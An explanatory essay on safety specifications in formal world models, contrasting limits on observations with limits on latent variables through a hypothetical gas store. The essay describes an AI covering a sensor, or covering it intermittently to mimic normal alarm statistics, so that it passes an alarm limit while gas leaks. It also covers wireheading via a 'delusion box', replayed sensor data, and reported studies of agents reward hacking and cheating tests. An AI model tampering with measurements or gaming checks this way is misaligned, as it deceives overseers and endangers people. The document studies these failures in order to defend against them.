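# Observation-based and latent-variable safety specifications in formal world models

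## What does it mean to write a safety specification over observations or over latent variables?

A formal world model describes mathematically how actions change the state of the world and what instruments then record. Engineers already use such models to prove that the controllers of aircraft and other machines behave acceptably. Some AI safety researchers want to do the same for AI systems. They would write a safety specification, which is a mathematical statement of which courses of events are acceptable, and then prove that the AI will stay within it, or will stray with at most some small probability.

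Whoever writes a safety specification has to choose which variables it refers to. It can refer to observations, which are quantities that an instrument or a person records directly, such as a sensor reading or a human rater's label. It can also refer to latent variables, which represent parts of the world that nobody records, so people or programs have to infer their values. For example, someone might infer a fire, which is a latent variable, from a smoke alarm's log, which is an observation.

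### The guaranteed-safe AI framework

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) named this line of work and gave it a general form in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They define a guaranteed-safe AI system as one that comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three parts. The world model describes how the system affects the outside world. The safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. The verifier proves that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or bounds the probability that it does. They trace this division back to a problem-solving program that Newell and Simon published in 1961.

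Without a world model, a verifier can only check relations between a system's inputs and outputs, such as whether a program ever emits a certain command. People mostly care about what happens after the output, and to check that, the verifier needs some account of what the output does.

A proof that a controller keeps leaks rare holds only "relative to the world model" because it is a theorem about the model's equations. If the equations leave out some way in which gas escapes, the theorem remains true even when gas escapes that way. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require the model to cover all potential future effects of the system and its environment that are relevant to the specification, and to err on the side of caution where feasible. They also require the model to describe the world in enough detail to express the specification, so a modeller must include a variable for leaks if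 the specification is about leaks.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design among its research areas, but says that the world models it requires "remain challenging to construct". Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has run a programme on this approach since mid-2024. The programme originally aimed to build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only through verifiable "gatekeeper" frameworks. In May 2026 the programme's director, Ammann, reported in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The programme has since moved towards tools with which AI agents can produce formally verified software and models, starting with cybersecurity. Ammann also explains why it matters how people write specifications. As AI agents take over the search for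 proofs, trust concentrates in the specifications and the assumptions around them, which humans have to understand and audit.

### A gas store, three actions and two specifications

In a hypothetical example, an AI looks after a gas store and makes one decision per shift. Gas leaks in 0.5% of shifts when the AI services the valve and in 30% when it doesn't. An alarm sounds in 99% of the shifts that have a leak and gives no false alarms.

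The AI can service the valve, do nothing, or cover the sensor. If it covers the sensor, it does not service the valve, and the alarm stays silent regardless of the gas level.

The operators are willing to live with a leak in one shift out of a hundred, and they have two candidate specifications on the table:

- alarm in at most 1% of shifts
- leak in at most 1% of shifts

The two specifications are nearly equivalent while the sensor is uncovered, since a leak rate of 1% produces an alarm rate of 0.99%. They differ only in how they treat covering the sensor.

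The formal model of the store has four parts. The states are "leak" and "no leak". The actions are the three just listed. A transition rule gives the probability of each state after each action: P(leak | service) = 0.005, and P(leak | do nothing) = P(leak | cover) = 0.30. An observation rule gives the probability of each record, given the state and the action: P(alarm | leak) is 0.99 with the sensor uncovered and 0 with it covered, and P(alarm | no leak) is always 0. Doing nothing and covering the sensor have the same transition probabilities, so they differ only in the observation rule.

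Dalrymple and colleagues use the same ingredients in a slightly more general form. Their world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and the next observation, because the modellers may not know which distribution is right. If all they know is that an unserviced valve leaks in somewhere between 25% and 35% of shifts, they can include every rate in that range, and a cautious verifier then has to check the worst of them. The AI's policy takes the past observations and actions and returns probabilities for the next action. The choice of specification changes what the verifier judges the policy by, but the policy works from the same records either way.

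### Sets of records and sets of states

In the framework's formal definition, a specification is any function that gives each pair of policy and world model a number between 0 and 1. This definition is deliberately broad and leaves open which variables the number depends on. Computer scientists who study controllers with imperfect sensors have distinguished more precisely between specifications over observations and specifications over latent variables.

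*Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games with Imperfect Information* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2007) uses observation-based specifications, defining an objective as a set of sequences of observations and actions. A course of events satisfies the objective if its sequence of observations and actions belongs to the set. So if two courses of events produce the same sequence, either both satisfy the objective or neither does, however much they differ in what happened.

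Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger (2009), in *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes*, start from the states instead. The models in their title are those in which actions have random effects and the controller sees the state only through observations. An objective here is a set of sequences of states and actions. They call it *visible* if it depends only on the observations: whenever one course of events satisfies it, so does every other with the same record. A latent-based specification is one that fails this test. (A trap for anyone who goes to these papers: both use the phrase "observation-based" for the controller's strategy and not for the objective.)

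Anyone can restate an observation-based specification in terms of latent states by listing every sequence of states that could produce an acceptable record. Restating a latent-variable specification in terms of observations works only when the record determines everything the specification depends on.

In both papers the state determines the observation, so each observation corresponds to a set of states. The gas store's alarm misses one leak in a hundred, so whether there is a leak does not by itself determine whether the alarm sounds. The model can account for this by including the alarm's condition in the state. A shift can then end in three states: leak with alarm, leak with silence, or no leak with silence. An alarm is consistent only with the first, while silence is consistent with the other two. The 2007 paper calls the set of states consistent with a given record the controller's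 *knowledge*, and after a silent shift that knowledge includes both a safe store and a leaking one. A specification over states can accept the safe store and reject the leaking one, but a specification over observations must accept both or reject both.

The sequences in both papers also contain the controller's own actions, so the operators could forbid the action "cover the sensor" and the specification would still formally be observation-based. Such a rule helps only against kinds of tampering that the operators have anticipated and modeled, and neither of the two candidates includes one.

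The textbook safety objective requires that the system never leave the acceptable states. No action in the gas store meets this objective over an endless series of shifts, and even a carefully serviced valve has about a 39% chance of leaking at least once in a hundred shifts. The operators instead apply a 1% probability limit to each shift. The observation-based candidate is P(alarm) ≤ 0.01, and the latent-based candidate is P(leak) ≤ 0.01.

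Writing a safety specification over observations does not make the mathematics easier in the worst case. Deciding whether any observation-based strategy can keep a system safe with probability 1 takes exponential time in general, and finding the highest achievable probability of staying safe is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can do it for every model. The 2009 paper proves all its hardness results for visible objectives, so they apply to specifications over observations. These results concern the search for a controller. Checking an existing finite controller against a finite model is much easier under either kind of specification. Computational difficulty is therefore a poor reason to prefer observations for either task.

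### Harm that no instrument records

Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the choice of variables only briefly. They remark that one may want to define a predicate such as "harm" over directly observable quantities, like a label that a human provides, but also over unobserved or even counterfactual ones. Their example of a counterfactual variable is how a group of wise humans would judge an outcome, which can't be recorded as a label because the group never actually makes the judgment.

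Several of their own proposed applications need specifications that refer to something unrecorded. A machine that screens orders for synthetic DNA records the ordered sequence, but the specification concerns whether someone could use that sequence to make a pathogen. A medical system has the recorded symptoms, but it must correctly identify their underlying cause.

The paper's appendix also sketches a definition of harm in a causal model, which is a network of variables with equations that determine each one from its causes. The modeller assigns each outcome a utility between 0 and 1, and sets a default utility that represents what is normal in the circumstances. An event causes harm if the actual outcome is worse than the default and some alternative event would have led to a better outcome. Suppose the AI does nothing and the gas leaks. Whether doing nothing caused harm, compared with servicing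 the valve, depends on whether this leak would have happened even with a serviced valve. Even a perfect log of leaks, let alone the alarm log, could not show this, because the shift with the serviced valve never took place.

A specification of this sort fits the broader definition, in which a specification is a function of both policy and model. It cannot be expressed as a set of acceptable state sequences, because whether it is satisfied depends on the model's equations as well as on what happened. ARIA's programme also allows such specifications. Ammann gives the example of an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome relative to a counterfactual in which the AI does nothing. Dalrymple and colleagues say that their definition of harm is only a starting point, and that implementing it in a complex world model is "to put it mildly, a challenge".

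### Who put the variable there?

A variable is latent if nothing records it. This is independent of who introduced the variable into the model, and all four combinations occur. A latent variable need not be something inside a neural network that nobody understands. For example, the leak in the gas store is latent, but everyone understands what it is.

| | People introduced it | An AI introduced it |
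|---|---|---|
| **Something records it** | Whether the alarm sounded during the shift | A running count of alarms over the past thirty shifts, which an AI chose to compute from the log |
| **Nothing records it** | Whether gas leaked during the shift | A factor *z* that a learning program added because it improved the forecasts of leaks |

The count in the top right cell is easy to interpret because anyone with the log can recompute it. The term "AI-added variable" is therefore best reserved for the bottom right cell, where there is no log to consult and no person who had a meaning in mind. Much of the unease about latent-based specifications concerns that cell and does not automatically apply to "leak".

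Even within that cell, a latent variable with a declared meaning differs from a coordinate of a neural network's internal state. A declared meaning is a statement such as "this variable is 1 when gas is escaping from the store, and 0 otherwise". The statement may be false of the variable, but people can test it. A coordinate is one number in a long list that a trained network computes while making its predictions. Training adjusted its role to improve those predictions, and nobody has stated what it stands for.

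*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes world models with both learned and named latent variables. In the first case, an agent learns a compressed representation of its observations and uses it as the state space of a world model, which a verifier then checks against a specification. The states in this model are learned coordinates. In the second, a language model responds to an unfamiliar environment by writing a small program in PRISM, a formal modelling language that automatic checkers can process, and the program serves as the world model. Its variables can have readable names, which give them a kind of declared meaning, although the language model chose those names. The agent would also keep estimating how far its model's predictions drift from the real environment. This estimate is useful, but it measures how well the model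 predicts, and a model can predict well even if one of its variables is misnamed.

Most learned world models do not have named latent variables. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) notes that these models compress complex observations into useful latent representations, but their designers do not typically set out to represent safety-relevant meaning in them. Operating assumptions and safety constraints often stay outside the model. A model may well contain information about leaks and still have no variable that can be used to write a specification such as P(leak) ≤ 0.01.

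### What the graded lists imply for the choice

Dalrymple and colleagues sort world models into levels from 0 to 5 and specifications into levels from 0 to 7, by how much safety each approach would provide if carried out successfully. Neither list separates observations from latent variables, but the level of the world model strongly influences which variables a specification can use.

At Level 1 the world model is a trained black-box simulator. If developers train it to predict sensor data, those predictions are its only variables with a settled meaning. They can write a specification over the predictions or over internal coordinates that nobody has interpreted. At Level 2 a learning system generates causal models, and people test it by checking whether it gives enough credence to human-made models, such as those in the scientific literature. At Level 3 the world model is a causal model,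 or a distribution over several, that human domain experts have fully audited. Machine learning may have helped to produce it, so it may contain variables added by AI, but a full audit includes at least asking what each variable represents. A specification such as "Leak in at most 1% of shifts" is therefore natural to write over a Level 3 model, whereas in a black-box simulator there may be no variable known to represent a leak.

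Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that designers might mix levels of rigour in a single system, modelling their sensors most rigorously and accepting weaker models of the social world. This makes observation-based specifications somewhat appealing, because the sensor may be the part of the model that people trust most. In the gas store, though, modelling the sensor's electronics rigorously is of little use if the model leaves out the possibility that a cloth covers the sensor.

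The list of specifications is less help, because both gas-store candidates would sit at Level 3, which is for hand-written specifications of limited properties that are fairly easy to express formally. At Level 4, the specification is a formula in probabilistic logic, but some of its predicates are neural networks that have learned to bind human concepts to physical states. The formula might be "the probability of leak(x) is at most 1%", with a trained classifier in place of a definition of "leak". Whether this specification is observation-based or latent-based depends on the classifier's input *x*. If *x* is the sensor log or a camera image, the verdict depends only on the records, so the specification is observation-based even though it contains the word "leak". If *x* is the state of the world model, the specification is latent-based, and the meaning of "leak" depends on the examples used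 to train the classifier.

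## How can a specification over observations hold while the harm still happens?

Suppose the operators of the gas store adopt the limit on alarms, a verifier proves that the AI meets it, and the world model is correct in every detail. Gas can still leak in 30% of shifts. The argument that explains this has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A specification over observations gives the same verdict on any two courses of events that leave the same record.
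2. Some harmful course of events leaves the same record as a harmless one.
3. So the specification either accepts the harmful course or rejects the harmless one.

Premise 1 is true by definition, though people can argue about what belongs in the record. Adding an instrument, for example, may distinguish two courses of events that previously produced the same record.

Premise 2 is true for some instruments and harms but not others. An overdrawn bank account will almost certainly show up in the ledger, because the overdraft consists of entries in the ledger. A gas leak, however, is separate from an entry in an alarm log, so either can occur without the other.

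Rejecting the harmless course is sometimes sensible. A laboratory may willingly discard every blood sample with a broken seal, even though many of those samples are good. The gas store can't do the equivalent, because a well-serviced store is silent in about 99.5% of shifts, and a specification that rejected silence would reject nearly all safe operation.

### Can the AI's actions lead to a harmful course with a clean record?

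For the argument to matter in practice, the AI's actions have to produce such a course with a probability worth worrying about. Even a serviced valve sometimes leaks without setting off the alarm, but this happens in only one shift in 20,000. The other two actions make it more common:

| Action | Leak | Alarm | Leak without alarm | Alarm in at most 1% of shifts? | Leak in at most 1% of shifts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
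| Service the valve | 0.5% | 0.495% | 0.005% | Yes | Yes |
| Do nothing | 30% | 29.7% | 0.3% | No | No |
| Cover the sensor | 30% | 0% | 30% | Yes | No |

Covering the sensor satisfies the alarm specification but violates the leak specification. It also has the lowest alarm rate of the three actions, so any procedure that minimizes the alarm rate will choose it.

The operators might try to fix this with a lower limit on alarms. A serviced store should produce an alarm about once in 200 shifts, so a log with no alarms for years would look suspicious. But the AI could never service the valve and cover the sensor in all but one randomly chosen shift in sixty. The alarm would then sound in 29.7% ÷ 60 = 0.495% of shifts, exactly as often as with a serviced valve and just as irregularly, while gas leaked in 30% of shifts. Because the two policies produce alarm logs with identical statistics, no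 specification over the alarm log can accept one and reject the other.

Recording the AI's actions as well would not help if the AI left a tarpaulin over the sensor during an action logged as "tidy the store".

The same reasoning shows when an alarm limit is good enough. Suppose the operators can establish that, whatever the AI does, a leak sets off the alarm with probability at least *d*. Then P(alarm) ≥ *d* × P(leak), so P(leak) ≤ P(alarm) / *d*. If *d* is 0.99, an alarm limit of 1% keeps the probability of a leak below about 1.01%, and the two specifications are practically interchangeable. If the AI can cover the sensor, *d* is 0 and there is no bound. The bound therefore depends on the lowest detection probability across all the actions open to the AI, and the sensor's accuracy in normal use is weak evidence of it.

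### What a controller can enforce without seeing everything

Control engineers studied a closely related problem in the 1980s. In *On observability of discrete-event systems*, Lin and Wonham (1988) considered a supervisor that sees only some of a machine's events and can switch only some of them on and off. They asked when it can hold the machine to a requirement, meaning a set of acceptable sequences of events.

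*Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages* (Cai, Zhang and Wonham, 2013) restates the two conditions that are together necessary and sufficient for a supervisor to enforce a requirement without leaving the machine stuck. The requirement must be *observable* and *controllable*. Two sequences are "lookalikes" if they become identical once the unobserved events are deleted, and a requirement is observable if lookalikes never call for different decisions. More exactly, if *s* and *s′* are lookalikes that are both acceptable so far, the requirement allows event σ after *s*, and σ can physically happen after *s′*, then the requirement must also allow σ after *s′*. A similar condition covers which sequences count as finished. A requirement is controllable if the supervisor never needs to block an event that it can't switch off.

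The rule "admit staff only if no gas has leaked" fails the first condition. The supervisor observes the same thing whether there has been a silent leak or no leak, but the rule requires the door to be closed only after a leak.

The rule "never cover the sensor" can't be expressed over the record alone, because covering the sensor may leave no trace there. A supervisor can still enforce it by keeping the action permanently switched off, which requires no observation. Cai and colleagues give a condition stricter than observability, called *normality*, for requirements that the record settles. Under normality, a possible sequence is acceptable exactly when its record matches that of some acceptable sequence. Unlike observability, normality rules out blocking events that nobody observes. A controller with poor sensors can therefore enforce some requirements that nobody could write over its observations,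 so the fact that an AI has only the sensor log to go on doesn't justify limiting its specification to the log.

A computer can test the observability condition on a finite model. Schmidt's *Supervision Under Partial Observation* gives a procedure that follows pairs of lookalikes through the model, and the computation it requires grows only polynomially with the number of states. Engineers can therefore find out whether troublesome lookalikes are reachable, although the answer covers only the events they included in the model.

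The classical theory also assumes that each type of event is either always recorded or never recorded. Covering a sensor breaks this assumption, because it changes whether later leaks reach the log. A modeller can work around this by treating "leak with alarm" and "leak in silence" as different events. *Relational Analysis of Sensor Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (Xiang, Fulton and Chong) instead builds the compromised sensor into the formal model. In its opening example, a vehicle decides whether to brake or accelerate based on its sensed speed and distance to an obstacle. It brakes when the readings are true and accelerates towards the obstacle when an attacker has compromised a sensor. In the gas store, by contrast, the controller itself tampers with the sensor.

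### Tampering, missing coverage and selection

There are at least three ways a specification over observations can hold while the harm still happens. They differ in how much they depend on a capable optimiser, meaning something that searches effectively for actions that score well.

Sensor tampering can happen by accident. A decorator might hang a dust sheet over the gas sensor, and an AI that chose among its three actions at random would cover the sensor in a third of shifts. Protecting the sensor makes such accidents less likely. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on AI alignment theory, writes in *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* that it seems hard to make sensors that a powerful AI cannot tamper with, but much easier to make sensors that randomly generated actions will not defeat. The better the protection, the more a successful tamperer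 has to search for a way around it. ARC worries that repeatedly strengthening this protection could produce AI systems that work well for a long time and then fail abruptly and catastrophically.

If no instrument measures a harm, the specification can hold while the harm happens, even without an optimiser. Suppose the store also holds a second gas that no instrument measures. If its valve wears out, people breathe the gas and the log records no leak, whatever policy the AI follows. An optimiser can make such a leak more likely, because an AI with a fixed amount of maintenance time has a reason to spend all of it on the valve with the alarm.

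The guaranteed-safe framework does not automatically catch this omission, because Dalrymple and colleagues ask the world model to cover only effects relevant to the specification. If the specification mentions only the alarm, and the second gas never affects the alarm, a model without the second gas meets the requirement. The specification "no toxic gas escapes" would make the second gas relevant, so the modellers would have to include it. But if they didn't know the gas was there, they would leave it out even with a latent-based specification.

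The remaining failure involves a proxy, which is a measurable stand-in for the thing people care about. A proxy can track harm well across ordinary policies but stop doing so once someone selects a policy for its score. This can happen even when the sensor measures the right gas and nobody has tampered with it. Suppose operators can choose from a hundred maintenance routines. With ninety-nine of them, gas leaks in between 0.5% and 2% of shifts, and the alarm catches 99% of the leaks. The last routine wears the seal, causing leaks in 5% of shifts, but they are so slow that the alarm catches only one in twenty. Its alarm rate is therefore 0.25%, the lowest of all. An operator who picks a routine at random will almost certainly avoid it, but one who picks the routine with the fewest alarms will choose it every time.

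ARC has a mathematical example of the same effect. The Fermat test checks whether a number *n* is prime by picking a random smaller number *a* and testing whether *a*ⁿ leaves remainder *a* when divided by *n*. Primes always pass. Most composite numbers soon fail, but a few, the Carmichael numbers, pass for every *a*. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. Someone who tests numbers at random can mostly ignore Carmichael numbers. But someone who searches for a number that passes the test and also has a property that is rare among primes and common among composites may well find one.

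This failure needs selection, but an operator with a spreadsheet can supply it without any intelligent agent. Stronger selection tends to make the failure worse. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Pan and colleagues across four domains, in which stronger optimisation could raise the proxy reward while lowering performance on the intended objective. It also cites work by Gao and colleagues on learned reward models, networks trained to predict how people would rate an output. Optimising too hard against such a model lowered the score given by a stronger reference model.

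### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) presents a simple formal model of tampering. It splits the world into an inner environment and a "delusion box" between that environment and the agent. The inner environment produces an observation, the box transforms it, and the agent receives the result. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and the program that the box runs. At first the box passes every observation through unchanged. Covering the gas sensor amounts to choosing a program that turns every reading into silence.

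They then ask which of four idealised agents would use the box. The reinforcement-learning agent maximises a reward between 0 and 1 that arrives as part of its observations. Let *p* be the probability it assigns to having a delusion box, and let *r* be the average reward it expects if it has one and leaves it alone. Programming the box to output a constant reward of 1 is worth more than *p*. Leaving the box alone is worth less than *pr* + (1 − *p*), even if the agent would earn the maximum in every world without a box. So the agent will use the box once *p* exceeds 1 / (2 − *r*), if not before. This threshold is about 67% when *r* is 0.5 and about 91% when *r* is 0.9, so an agent that does well without using the box may need to be more certain that it has one before using it.

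The goal-seeking agent is closest to the gas store, because Ring and Orseau define its goal as a function of its observations only. It also values reaching the goal sooner, so it will use the box if doing so can produce a satisfying sequence of observations in fewer steps than achieving the goal in the inner environment would take. The prediction-seeking agent gains utility from predicting its inputs correctly, so it programs the box to give it predictable ones. Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box, because the box would cut it off from information about the inner environment.

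The arguments for these results are informal, and the agents are ideal planners that no computer could run. The knowledge-seeking agent has a reason to leave its sensors alone, but that does not make it safe, because nothing in its utility function counts against opening the valve to see what happens. The goal-seeking agent still shows something that applies to real systems, which is that if success is defined over observations, an agent can succeed by controlling them.

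A safety specification is not a goal, so an AI can meet the alarm limit without trying to keep the alarm silent. The optimisation can come from the engineers' own search. If they generate many easily produced policies and keep the first one that the verifier approves, they may find the policy that covers the sensor, whatever the AI is trying to do.

### Evidence that AI systems act on the measurement

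Current AI agents often pursue a high score on a task in ways that its designers did not intend, which researchers call reward hacking or cheating. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI capabilities, published a summary of its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled human takes. It defined cheating as improving the result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallowed. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than for any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

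The estimate depended heavily on what METR did with the cheating attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement of the model's capabilities, but the spread is informative for the same-record argument. Estimates from the same set of runs differ by a factor of more than twenty, depending on whether the attempts are counted as successes based on the score alone or as failures based on how the score was obtained.

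Later studies have measured how common this behaviour is across models. Phan and colleagues, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, gave nine agents tasks in ten categories, with an opportunity to cheat in each. Overall scores ranged from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7. Reminders to work honestly often helped but did not reliably prevent cheating, and agents that said they suspected an honesty test cheated no less. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad and colleagues (2026) gave seven frontier agents machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts and judged 57.1% of the runs to be reward hacking. Prompts that stressed validity lowered the figure by only 6.2 percentage points. The agents often submitted results they had recognised as invalid.

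All these tests made a shortcut available. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) removed it by setting programming tasks in an environment where the answer could not leak. Nearly every model still tried to obtain the answer instead of working it out, mostly on the hardest problems. This separates whether an AI tends to target the measurement from whether it can reach it, a distinction the gas store example does not make. Removing a shortcut can make a specification over observations sound again without changing the tendency. Gui thinks the models learned the habit in training environments that did leak answers. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in AI evaluation, reports a result from another benchmark that fits this explanation. DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes at a rate of 0.6%, while a variant with further reinforcement learning did so at 13.9%. The survey treats this as suggestive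 evidence from one family of models.

An agent's surroundings also affect whether it cheats. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with over 20,000 AI agents. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated.

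None of these percentages is a fixed property of a model. *EvalSafetyGap* warns that such rates are specific to the tasks and the agent software, and that comparisons across models do not show a general effect of scale. For example, the security company Gray Swan's tracker put Claude Opus 5.5 at 4.1% and Grok 4.7 at 50.9%, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. Both rates are well below the models' CheatBench scores, although the order is the same. The lowest rate was 0.8%, for GPT-6.2 Astra. The test is fairly small, with 25 scenarios in 11 environments, according to Faisal's (2026) *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. Low rates are encouraging, but Phan and colleagues caution that a low score on their own benchmark shows only that an agent passed up the opportunities they had planted.

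None of these experiments involved a formally verified system or a physical hazard like gas. But they make premise 2 harder to dismiss as purely theoretical, because ordinary commercial models try to obtain the passing record without doing the work, and often succeed.

### Where specifications over observations work well

Engineers have good reasons to write requirements over observations, and many of these requirements work. A boiler controller that has to keep the gauge reading below a certain pressure does in practice keep the boiler below that pressure, because its adjustments to the burner and feed water don't interfere with the gauge. Cai and colleagues apply their methods to a guideway and to automated guided vehicles, where the supervisor misses some events but nothing in the system is trying to hide them. Sensors in such systems may drift or break, but their faults don't depend on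 which readings would satisfy the requirement, so engineers can measure how often the faults occur and allow for them.

The detection probability *d* in the earlier bound is roughly the same for a boiler whatever the controller does, so testing the gauge under normal conditions gives a fair estimate of *d* in operation. A long record of success with thermostats and boilers does not show that a specification over observations is enough for a capable AI, because the same gauge may have a *d* of 0.99 under every action a simple controller can take and close to 0 under some sequence of actions that only a good planner would find.

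Anyone who defends the alarm limit for the gas store therefore has to argue that leaks will set off the alarm whatever the AI does. This claim is about leaks as well as alarms, so stating it formally requires a world model with a variable for the leak.

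## How far can better measurement repair a specification over observations?

The alarm limit fails in the gas store because the AI can reduce *d*, the lowest probability that a leak sets off the alarm, to 0. To raise *d*, engineers can add sensors, build sensors that resist interference, test the sensors at moments the AI can't predict, or train software to recognise tampering. They can also limit something simpler that the harm depends on, instead of trying to measure the harm itself.

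### Adding more sensors

Suppose the operators install a second alarm, which also misses 1% of leaks, and count a shift as bad if either alarm sounds. If the alarms miss leaks independently, they both miss a given leak with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, which raises *d* from 0.99 to 0.9999.

Most of this gain disappears if a common cause, such as a power cut, occasionally silences both alarms at once. If this happens during a leak with probability *c*, the probability that both alarms miss the leak is *c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.0001. When *c* is 1%, this is about 1.01%, and eight more alarms on the same power supply would barely change it. If the AI covers both alarms with a tarpaulin, *c* is 1.

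Sensors that fail for different reasons therefore help. The operators could weigh the gas tanks and compare the lost weight with the amount customers drew off. A tarpaulin over the alarms does not change the weight, so to hide a leak the AI would also have to falsify the scales by the right amount. If it got the amount wrong, the records would conflict, and the operators could treat any conflict as a violation. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an AI that hacks one of two cameras in a vault, which leaves blatantly inconsistent footage.

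ARC considers a much larger version of this, with many redundant sensors and teams of people who try to defeat them. The sensors would only have to help judges decide whether a particular set of recorded actions and observations might be the result of tampering, not reliably reveal whether AI systems were seizing control, and the judges could apply a very conservative standard. But ARC points out that if a "sensor reading" is whatever ends up in a dataset in some data centre, a successful AI rebellion could erase the evidence from every sensor. The shared storage would then be a common cause, like the tarpaulin.

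Redundancy also requires several ways to measure the same thing. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection* doubts that anyone can build robust and redundant measurements for most of the important tasks people want advanced AI to do. Weighing a gas tank is easy, but it is much less clear what would count as an independent second measurement of whether legal advice is good.

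### Sensors that erase their own keys

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose "provably compliant hardware", physical devices that provably meet a formal specification, such as a lock that opens if and only if someone uses the correct key. They list "provably valid sensors" among the challenge problems for other researchers, so such sensors are a goal rather than a finished design.

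In the gas store, such a sensor might be a sealed case containing the gas detector and a secret cryptographic key. The device uses the key to sign each reading. Anyone can check the signature, but nobody can produce one without the key. The case also contains instruments to detect intrusion. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest measuring temperature, electric and magnetic fields, radiation, acceleration and pressure. If these instruments detect an attack, the device erases its key, which security engineers call zeroisation, and can no longer sign anything. The operators count every shift without a signed reading as a violation, so the AI gains nothing by opening the case or forging the log.

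This relies on the case detecting every kind of intrusion. Tegmark and Omohundro want proofs that it would detect "every physically possible attack", which would require a formal model of both the hardware and the attacker's abilities. They describe a chip attack in which a rare instruction gradually charges a hidden capacitor until a backdoor opens. An attacker can add such a flaw at the factory, before there is any key to erase, so they would protect the manufacturing process too. They acknowledge that self-destructing parts give an attacker an easy way to disable the equipment. In the gas store, someone who only wanted to stop the monitoring could do so by shaking the case.

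Even a perfect device of this kind would show only that the reading came from an intact sensor. If the AI puts a plastic bag over the case, the sensor correctly detects no gas inside the bag and signs that reading, even if there is gas in the room. Likewise, an intact camera will sign an image of a photograph placed in front of it. The operators could extend the seal to the whole room, so that bringing in a bag counts as an intrusion. But the AI has to enter the room to service the valve, so the seal can't keep it out.

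### Challenges that the AI can't predict

The Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges in 2010, hid its attacks by replaying old sensor data. According to *Dynamic Watermarking* (Satchidanandan and Kumar, 2016), it recorded 21 seconds of sensor values before each attack and played them in a loop while the centrifuges broke apart.

Operators can expose a recording by making small random changes to a machine's inputs and checking whether the readings respond. Mo and Sinopoli developed this idea against replay attacks under the name "physical watermarking". Satchidanandan and Kumar extend it to attackers who can report any values they like. Their simplest system has a single state *x*, such as a temperature, which changes according to

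*x*[*t*+1] = *a* *x*[*t*] + *b* *u*[*t*] + *w*[*t*+1]

where *u* is the control input, *w* is random noise with variance σ_w², and *a* and *b* are known constants. The controller calculates *u* from the reported values *z* by a rule that the attacker also knows. An attacker who controls the sensor can therefore work out *u*, simulate the equation with made-up noise, and report the simulation without ever looking at the real system. Nobody can detect this from the data, because the made-up noise has the same statistics as the real noise.

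To prevent this, the actuator, which is the component that applies the input, adds a secret random number *e*[*t*] at each step, with variance σ_e². It then runs two tests on the reported values:

- After subtracting everything the equation predicts, including the effect of *e*, the remainder should have variance σ_w².
- After subtracting everything except the effect of *e*, the remainder should have variance *b*²σ_e² + σ_w².

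The simulated readings fail both tests because they contain no trace of *e*. The attacker could pass the second test by simulating larger noise, but would then fail the first by a wider margin.

Satchidanandan and Kumar prove that if the reports pass both tests in the long run, the attacker's distortion of the noise has zero average power. To pass both tests, the distortion must be uncorrelated with *e*. The attacker sees *e* and the real noise only as a mixture, so any distortion tailored to the noise would also be correlated with *e*. A distortion unrelated to both adds variance, which the first test detects.

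The proof assumes a linear system with known constants, secure communications and an uncompromised actuator. It also relies on an average over unlimited time, which false readings confined to one afternoon don't affect. That is a serious gap if a single unreported leak could kill someone. In practice, engineers test over a finite period and must balance fast detection against false alarms. *Sensor Switching Control Under Attacks Detectable by Finite Sample Dynamic Watermarking Tests* (2019) contrasts watermarking, an active defence, with passive methods, which look for bad sensors without disturbing the system.

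A version for the gas store could use a harmless tracer gas that also triggers the sensor. At a random moment in each shift, a sealed box flips a coin and releases a puff of tracer only on heads. The operators compare the sensor's readings with the coin flips. Readings that don't depend on the gas in the room, whether from a covered sensor or a forged log, match each flip with probability 1/2. They pass 20 challenges with probability 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million.

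A working sensor that misses 1% of puffs would fail at least one of the 20 challenges about 9.5% of the time. If the operators allow one mismatch, the working sensor fails the test only about 0.45% of the time, while the unrelated reading's chance of passing rises to about one in 50,000. Passing is still good evidence that the sensor works, and it applies beyond normal use because each puff tests the sensor under whatever conditions the AI has created.

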